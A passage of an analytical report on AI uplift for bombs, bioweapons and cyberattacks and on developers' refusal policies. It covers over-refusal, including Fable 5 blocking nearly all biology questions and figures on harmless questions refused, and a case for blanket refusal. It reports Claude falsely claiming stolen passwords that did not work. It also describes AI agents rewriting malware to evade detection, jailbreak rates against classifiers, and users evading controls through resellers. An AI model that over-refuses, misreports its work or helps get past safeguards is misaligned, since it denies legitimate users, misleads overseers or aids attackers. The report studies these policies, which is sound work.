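Two recent tests suggest such advice is easy to get. In one, Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 models and judged 32% of the responses usable. The models refused about 80% of the questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and getting firearms.

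The US Government Accountability Office tested four leading chatbots in April 2026, two on a bombing scenario and two on an attack on the electrical grid. Within 12 hours investigators had plans they judged feasible, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). They checked the plans with a bomb squad commander and others, which is better evidence that the plans would work than a model's own confidence. But they ran each chatbot only once, nobody built anything, and no second team tried to write a plan with a search engine. Amazon's planning trial included that comparison and found material uplift only for radiological weapons, but it didn't cover ordinary bombs.

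### Advice for experienced fighters

The best evidence of practical gains with explosives comes from people who already knew how to make them. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram and published her findings in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes them. Both of the group's main factions had special units that put questions to AI models and passed the answers to commanders.

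Former members said that AI had helped them make more powerful bombs, repair weapons and work out what had gone wrong after an attack. One said the group used to send 200 fighters on an operation but had learned from AI that 20 could sometimes be enough. These fighters could try the advice, see what happened and ask again, which a lone bomb-maker usually can't do. They also had the practical skill to use a short suggestion that would mean little to a novice.

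Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. The improvements interviewees described could also have come from the group's growing experience, or from other things foreign jihadists may have taught commanders when they came to the camps to teach them how to use AI. Still, several people independently described specific improvements, which is better evidence than a chat log on a dead attacker's phone.

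Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of the interviews to 2023 and 2024, so many of the accounts concern models much weaker than today's. But better models don't remove every practical obstacle. ABC News mentions users in Yemen who tried and failed to build missiles with help from Anthropic's model Claude.

### When the answer is the tool

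A person who gets instructions for making an explosive or a poison still has to carry them out, whereas a model can write the program for a computer attack itself. If the program works, the user can run it without understanding it and without any manual skill, so a correct answer can need almost no further work before it is usable.

An AI agent, a model that can use software and take a series of actions, makes it easier still to get from instructions to a working computer attack. It can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Suppose each new version independently has a 5% chance of working. An agent that tests 100 versions overnight has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that works. Someone who can make only three attempts at a physical device with the same odds has a 14% chance. The agent's real advantage may be smaller, because it can repeat the same mistake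 in every version, or larger, because it can learn from each failure.

A grader should also look for different things in answers about computer attacks, because code with no explanation may be more useful than ordered steps, and an agent may never show the user the steps.

Developers have described criminals who seem to depend on this help. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone in Britain was charging $400 to $1,200 for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The seller apparently couldn't write or fix the hardest parts without Claude. This is one of the clearest public examples of AI helping a person with limited skill make something they couldn't have made alone. But Anthropic inferred the seller's ability from the conversations, and without Claude the seller might have hired a programmer or bought another criminal's software.

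Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises Anthropic's review of 832 accounts it banned over a year for malicious computer activity. About 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI to write malware or other attack tools. This figure does not show how many of the tools worked, or how many of the users could have written them without AI.

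Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, goes further and concludes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". In most of the computer attacks it describes, AI agents carried out or coordinated the work while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. One criminal went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's system in about three hours. In another attack, agents did nearly all the work of collecting access credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

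A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security software could detect its tools, rewrite any that it caught, and check again. This is the same loop of running, testing and correcting, with the defender's own software showing which tools need fixing, and bomb-makers have no equivalent to it.

The evidence for speed and scale is strong, but it is weaker for the claim about unsophisticated attackers, because several of the attackers in Anthropic's main examples were already skilled. The espionage group was probably working for a state, and the fastest thefts involved people linked to an established extortion gang. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they aren't typical. It defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than without it, but it couldn't observe the same criminals working without Claude.

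Computer criminals still need skills that a program doesn't supply. One member of the extortion network ran a large automated operation but left parts of it exposed on the internet, along with passwords. An attacker also has to find a target with a suitable weakness, turn stolen data into money and avoid arrest. AI can help with some of this, but the attacker may not notice its mistakes there until they are arrested.

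An agent's report of success can also be wrong. In a state-backed campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The attackers could check by trying to log in.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

The September 2026 report also describes five people or groups whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes no company had published such evidence before. All the users appear to have been working scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, rather than beginners following a recipe.

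| Who used Claude | What Claude did | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Users of a shared AI platform for virologists, one with a proposal for work at a military institute | Its classifier blocked the proposal; Claude later helped edit research documents | Whether the work had a military purpose |
| A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped plan studies and analyse data over several weeks | How far the laboratory work had gone |
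| A customer of an account reseller, writing for a state-associated laboratory | Drafted a complete grant application on another group of viruses | Whether the planned research went ahead |
| A state-supported researcher studying venoms | Helped build a catalogue of toxins and software to redesign them | Whether anyone wanted them for anything except medicines |
| A researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme | Helped with the designs and progress reports | Why the researcher wanted the reports to be vague |

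Anthropic inferred the risk from the content of the research, the institutions behind it and the users' efforts to hide their identities and locations. In the first case, a proposal that seemed to come from civilian researchers described work at a military institute. The research could have made a virus spread more easily or evade immunity, but similar work can lead to vaccines. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the people running the platform returned within days.

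The amount of help varied a lot. In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the help was mostly clerical. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, wrote the third user's grant application in about an hour, including the main hypothesis and the design of the experiments, which might take a scientist weeks. But writing the application may not be the bottleneck in a project that also needs money, a secure laboratory and months of experiments. The proposal was also to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

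Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It describes the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers of concern want its models and routinely evade its controls, not as evidence of an imminent biological threat from Claude's help. It reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

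Outside experts were even more cautious. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz said the evidence couldn't establish any link to a state weapons programme, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). All the pathogens involved already cause public health problems somewhere, and armies study diseases to protect their own troops. Disguising an account may indicate a secret programme, or just that a scientist in a blocked country wants the same tools as foreign colleagues. To tell the difference, Koblentz would want to see the researchers' publications, their institutions' links and funding, and other evidence that the country has a weapons programme.

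These cases also don't match the danger that many officials and researchers have in mind. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They thought the main threat was AI lowering the barrier for less skilled people and states. Anthropic's five cases involve trained people with institutional backing, and Claude mostly sped up research they were already doing. Novices may be making similar attempts, but Anthropic publishes only its most notable cases, so we can't tell from them how many novices try or how far they get.

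## Where should refusal effort go?

Developers have to decide what their models will refuse without knowing how many people want to cause harm or how much an answer would help them. They do know that doctors, students and vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions about viruses and poisons that an attacker might. Refusing all of these questions would keep a model from helping attackers, but it would also deny answers to people with legitimate reasons to ask.

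Developers use five main policies, often several at once.

| Policy | What happens to steps and detail | Main cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the whole request | The model gives neither steps nor background | People with innocent reasons get nothing |
| Answer in general terms | The model explains the subject but leaves out details that someone could act on | Researchers who need the details must look elsewhere |
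| Run a classifier on a few subjects | The classifier blocks dangerous content on those subjects, with or without steps | It also blocks some harmless questions nearby |
| Remove training data | The model can still write steps, but they are more likely to be wrong | The model knows less about legitimate work in the field |
| Give vetted users wider access | Approved users get details that the public doesn't | Applying takes effort, and some people won't qualify |

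### General answers in place of refusals

OpenAI used to train its models to refuse any request that closely resembled a request for help with wrongdoing, so whether a model answered depended heavily on how the request sounded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests for the same information about igniting fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded more malicious.

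With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI switched to what it calls safe completions. The model now has to consider whether its answer would make a harmful act materially easier, which OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation". Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, suggesting ideas and disclosing sensitive data can all count. Someone who asks how car thieves operate can get a broad account of well-known methods, but not instructions. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information.

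During training, one automatic grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety, and another does the same for helpfulness. The model's reward is the product of the two scores. A detailed answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety earns 0.18. A general answer that scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.5, so training favors the general answer. Helpfulness includes offering safer alternatives, so a polite refusal with good suggestions can also earn a decent reward.

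Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of the same model, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and tested both on 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless. The two versions were about equally safe, but the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. In a separate test on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers found the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time and the refusing version 30%. The safe-completion version did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, although the researchers think most of the extra failures were minor.

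It is hard to tell how much useful work the half-point gain represents. A bare refusal scores 1 and safety advice that doesn't help with the task scores 2, so a model can raise its average just by adding such advice to its refusals. A vaccine researcher who needs the missing detail still has to find it elsewhere.

Yuan and colleagues also found that GPT-5's failures were less serious than o3's. Among the biology answers that broke OpenAI's policy, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe completions may not explain the whole improvement. A language model judged the severity, and such graders often mistake a convincing answer for a correct one.

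### Classifiers for a few catastrophic subjects

Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on examples it generates from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what content to allow. The classifiers concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they screen for dangerous content whether or not the answer has numbered steps.

The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it took a lot of compute to run. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage version that uses less. A simple check of patterns inside the model screens every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. The first check can have a high false alarm rate because a false alarm only leads to a second check.

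| | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests refused because of the classifiers | 0.38% | 0.05% |

The lower refusal rate comes from a month of real use with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers made 198,000 attempts to beat the new system, over more than 1,700 hours, and found one serious weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that no attack produced answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This test makes sense for an attacker who needs help with a whole project, but someone stuck on one step may need only one answer.

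A classifier can wrongly block a small group far more often than the average of 0.05%. If one request in a thousand came from a professional biologist, and the classifier wrongly blocked half of those and no others, the overall rate would be 0.05%.

Biologists were hindered most when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company blocked almost all biology questions at first because the only alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. Fable 5 passed the blocked questions to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports an immediate backlash from AI researchers.

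In August Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology questions sent to Opus 5 by about 85%. Ordinary questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now usually get through. But the classifier still catches questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The classifier also has a safety margin, so by design it blocks some questions that are very likely harmless.

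Passing a question to a weaker model is gentler than refusing it, but the protection depends on how much weaker that model is. On the virology troubleshooting test described earlier, Opus 5 scored only four percentage points below Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5. For questions like those, legitimate users lose little from the switch, and an attacker probably loses little too, unless Opus 5's own safeguards block the answer. The gap between the models may be much wider on long research tasks.

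### Removing the knowledge itself

A classifier works only while the developer controls the computers that run the model. Once people can download the model, the developer needs a safeguard built into it, and one option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data.

The Chinese developer Moonshot filtered cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtered model was still far better at hacking. General programming skill probably makes up for much of the missing material. Removal may work better in fields that depend on specific facts a model can't easily work out.

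Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA sequences, and its developers left out those of viruses that infect humans. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which other researchers restored the missing ability to a modest degree. This is some evidence that removing data makes misuse harder but not impossible.

Removing training data also affects all users equally. A developer can switch off a classifier for a trusted vaccine laboratory, but the model still can't give that laboratory facts it never learned. Users may not notice such a gap as they would a refusal, because the model may still write a list of steps and fill the gap with a guess.

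### Wider access for vetted researchers

Developers can reduce the burden of safeguards on scientists by checking who they are. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions a less restricted service and acknowledges that the standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers. A newer scheme, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, asks organisations to prove their identity and describe their research. They must also have controls against misuse by their own staff and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI also offers GPT-Rosalind to vetted developers and government partners working on defences against biological threats, according to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

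Anthropic sells essentially one model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the public version, Fable 5.2, has safeguards that block or limit risky work, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2. In the early vetting, in 2025, Anthropic's staff manually examined each organisation's legitimacy, security and compliance with the company's policies.

Vetting makes sense for a university or drug company. It helps independent researchers and students less, because OpenAI requires an affiliation it can verify. Vetting also can't rule out misuse by someone inside an approved institution, which is why Chan and colleagues single out insiders as a distinct risk. Trained biologists may need help with only a few stages of a dangerous project, and they are also the most likely to pass the checks. The five biology cases Anthropic disclosed involved working scientists,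 some of whom reached its models through resellers or shared platforms.

Vetting is still useful because it leaves a record of who asked for what, and an insider who misuses access risks losing a career as well as an account. But vetting is a stronger reason to give detailed answers about ordinary dual-use research than to help with the few things that could cause a catastrophe.

### Three tiers of biology questions

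In *BioTIER* (July 2026), Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues try to separate those categories. BioTIER is SecureBio's test of refusals. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 questions, and each question had to pass three rounds of review.

| Tier | Questions | Recommended policy |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance: narrow subjects with the highest risk | 249 | Remove from training data and refuse to everyone, apart from researchers who check the removal |
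| Biomedical research with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Answer only for verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related biology: harmless questions, including general ones about dangerous subjects | 144 | Answer for everyone |

The researchers asked each of 52 models every question ten times. For questions in the first two tiers, the correct response to an ordinary user was to refuse. Three smaller AI models decided by majority vote whether each answer contained the specific information requested. An answer that supplied it counted as a failure, even with a warning, but a general answer that left it out counted as a refusal, so a good safe completion passes. This measures safeguards far more directly than the 89.6% figure from the novices' trial, which relied on participants' own reports.

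Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the questions in the top two tiers, more than any other model, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. But Sonnet 4.6 also answered the smallest share of harmless questions, 76.3%. Most models answered more than 98% of them, and most of the other cautious Claude models answered between 86% and 89%.

Those figures exaggerate the effect on everyday biology, because the researchers deliberately chose many harmless questions close to the boundary, and the Claude models' mistakes clustered there. The harmless questions were also generally shorter and less practical than the dangerous ones, so a model could do fairly well by reacting to practical detail without understanding the risk.

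The researchers tested four models again on 2 July 2026, using the same questions and grading.

| Model | Refused in the first test | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

All four answered almost the same share of harmless questions as before. Encouragingly, Google evidently found a way to refuse many more dangerous questions without refusing many more harmless ones. But the other changes mean a safety score can go out of date within weeks, even when the model's name stays the same.

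Marshall and colleagues also found that one subject in the highest tier, which they don't name, accounted for more than 40% of the questions that the four most cautious models answered when they should have refused. Most of the 52 models answered every question about that subject. Either developers had overlooked it or they disagreed with SecureBio's experts about how dangerous it was.

BioTIER doesn't measure whether the answers were correct, so a model that rarely refuses may still provide little uplift. The researchers describe their results as an upper limit on the information people can get, but this holds only for direct questions in English, because they didn't test jailbreaks, other languages or long conversations.

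### The case for refusing any usable steps

A cautious developer might refuse every procedural answer that could help someone cause serious harm without waiting for proof of uplift, because that proof always arrives late. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, a wrong choice ruined many attempts, and newer models already get that choice right. A trial with reassuring results may therefore have tested models that hardly anyone still uses.

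Wrongly refusing a biologist is also a less serious mistake than helping someone start a pandemic. The biologist loses some time, and the developer can fix the problem in the next update, as Anthropic partly did with Fable 5, but an update can't reverse the harm from a pandemic.

This argument is stronger because the experts' own judgments are uncertain. MCNAIR notes that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, though it gave outside reviewers a near-final version to assess some other risks. If a company relies on its own judgment about the worst risks, it is reasonable to leave room for error.

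A rule about steps is also more practical, because testers can spot an ordered procedure far more quickly than experts can judge whether it would work.

But refusing all such steps on every subject would have serious downsides. Delays to medical research can also do irreversible harm to patients who needed the treatment sooner. And many procedures add little to what a search engine provides. This was the case in three of the four weapons fields in Amazon's trial, though the researchers couldn't rule out smaller gains there.

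The argument from irreversible harm is also about subject matter more than step-by-step format. It supports a wide safety margin around a few subjects where a single success could be catastrophic, and that margin should cover dangerous paragraphs as well as lists. It gives much less reason to treat a plan for a small theft as cautiously as a plan for an epidemic.

### The case for targeting bottlenecks

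Another approach is to withhold help that would get someone past the stage where most attempts fail. The radio repair example suggests that there is more reason to refuse a short answer about the hardest stage of a dangerous project than a long list of steps for the easy stages.

The large laboratory trial supports this idea, because many people failed at cloning after choosing the wrong parts or method. The right advice would have told them which option to choose without giving a procedure, so a test that looked for numbered steps might have missed it.

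This policy should also restrict students less, because a model could freely explain the well-known parts of a subject. OpenAI's rule already does part of this by covering troubleshooting and ideas. Amazon applied similar reasoning when it retrained and retested its model after the trial found material uplift in only one field.

The bottleneck is hard to identify. For a novice it may be choosing the right parts, for a trained biologist diagnosing an undocumented failure, and for a bomb-maker getting supplies. Once a model helps people past one hard stage, the next hardest becomes the bottleneck, and information that used to be fairly harmless starts to matter.

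Developers can't easily consult outsiders about this, either, because a published list of bottlenecks would show attackers what to work on. Even a secret list can have gaps, as BioTIER's unnamed subject suggests. Automatic graders can't yet reliably identify the crucial step because they still pass too many faulty procedures.

Developers already seem to differ in which questions their models refuse. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models were more likely to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, while refusals by recent OpenAI and Google models were concentrated more on practical ones. Focusing on practical questions affects fewer students and teachers, but it doesn't necessarily target bottlenecks. Choosing a feasible approach is a fairly conceptual problem, and an attacker may need more help with that than with the lab work.

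Targeting bottlenecks therefore works best for setting priorities within a dangerous subject. Experts can decide which kinds of help matter most, and developers can tune their classifiers accordingly, with some margin for what the experts have missed. Targeting bottlenecks would be risky as the only rule, because it would allow any help not yet recognised as important.

### The case for controlling materials

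Some people would put more of the effort into physical controls, arguing that an attacker can replace a refused answer much more easily than a refused delivery. BioTIER provides good evidence for the first half of this claim. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 restricted questions, so someone refused by a more careful model could usually get an answer there. Adding five more models raised the total only to 388.

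Refusals by the most cautious models still matter if the less cautious ones give much worse answers. Nobody checked DeepSeek-V3.1's 379 answers, so we don't know how many would have helped someone cause harm. But Marshall and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months, so refusals by closed models would gain little time.

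Chatbot refusals also don't stop anyone who knows how to use specialised biological design tools directly. Chan and colleagues report that 61.5% of the potentially dangerous tools in one detailed assessment were fully open-source.

Many biological projects eventually require turning a digital design into real DNA, a step Chan and colleagues call a critical control point. Companies that make DNA to order can check what a customer wants before they make it. The check applies whether the design came from Claude, a downloaded model or a textbook. Unlike a chatbot's refusal, it can also stop a skilled person who never used AI.

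But screening also has weaknesses. It has often compared orders with known dangerous sequences, and AI can help design sequences that do the same job but look different. Chan and colleagues note that all the AI agents in one test did better than the median expert at a task that involved evading screening. Machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory could also let users bypass the companies that screen orders. Developers of screening systems will have to shift from checking what a sequence resembles toward checking what it does.

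Anthropic argues that cheaper DNA, standard kits and widely available equipment have made supplies less of a bottleneck in biology. If so, existing physical controls stop fewer people than they used to, but tightening them could also do more good because fewer practical obstacles remain.

Physical controls work much better against some dangers than others. Limiting supplies can hinder someone who wants to build a bomb, as the allegations about the Palm Springs bomber's supplier suggest, although many supplies have ordinary uses. When a model writes a program for a computer attack, no delivery can be intercepted, so developers have to rely on controlling the model and helping defenders fix their systems before they are attacked.

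### Working out the priorities

The extra harm from an answer equals the number of attempts, times the increase in each attempt's chance of success, times the harm from each success.

Suppose two groups of people want help. The first is large and could do limited damage, while the second is tiny and could do enormous damage.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 10 |
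| Added chance of success | 1 percentage point | 0.2 percentage points |
| Harm from each success | 10 units | 100,000 units |
| Extra harm from answering | 100 units | 2,000 units |
| Harm prevented by refusal if 90% can use an unrestricted model | 10 units | 200 units |

The answer helps the first group five times as much per attempt as the second, and a hundred times as many people in the first group try. Refusing the second group still prevents twenty times as much harm, because the harm it could cause is so much more severe. A safety test that counts every harmful answer as one failure doesn't measure severity, so relying on it might direct most of the refusal effort to the first group.

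The numbers for the second group would be almost impossible to check. If an answer made each of ten attempts 0.2 percentage points more likely to succeed, it would add an average of 0.02 successes, so all ten would usually fail whether or not the model refused. If the answer raised the success rate from 0.2% to 0.4%, a trial would need nearly 12,000 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest public wet-lab trial had about 76 per arm, so developers will have to act on estimates for the worst harms.

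An answer's format matters only through its effect on the chance of success. Suppose that 0.15 of the second group's 0.2 points come from a one-sentence diagnosis and the other 0.05 from a numbered procedure. A rule that blocks only procedures would prevent 500 units of harm, while one that blocks only the diagnosis would prevent 1,500.

The availability of unrestricted models changes the result more than either of these details. If 90% of the second group can get the same help elsewhere, refusal prevents only 200 units there. That is still twice the 100 units it would prevent in the first group if nobody in that group had an alternative. If more than 95% of the second group could switch, refusal would prevent more in the first group.

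That calculation assumes that the unrestricted model is just as helpful. If it provides only half the added chance of success, refusing prevents 1,100 units, 200 from the people with no alternative and 900 from those who settle for worse advice. So the value of a refusal depends on how much less helpful the best unrestricted model is. Developers need to measure that gap on the dangerous task itself, since general test scores may not reflect it.

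Harm to legitimate users can also change the decision. Suppose the refusals aimed at the second group also block 5,000 harmless questions, and each wrongly blocked question does 0.1 units of harm. The total is 500 units, which is well justified if the refusals prevent 2,000 units of harm but not if they prevent 200. If the developer then cuts the number of wrongly blocked questions by 85%, the total falls to 75 units and the policy is worthwhile even when it prevents only 200. Precise refusals become more important as unrestricted models improve, because refusals then prevent less harm to offset each mistake.

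Physical controls don't lose value when people can switch models. A check on materials that stopped half of the second group's attempts would prevent 1,000 units of the extra harm, five times what refusal prevents once 90% can switch. It would also prevent half of any harm the group would have caused without AI. But an AI company can't install screening at a DNA supplier, and dropping a classifier that adds about 1% to its computing costs wouldn't improve anyone else's checks.
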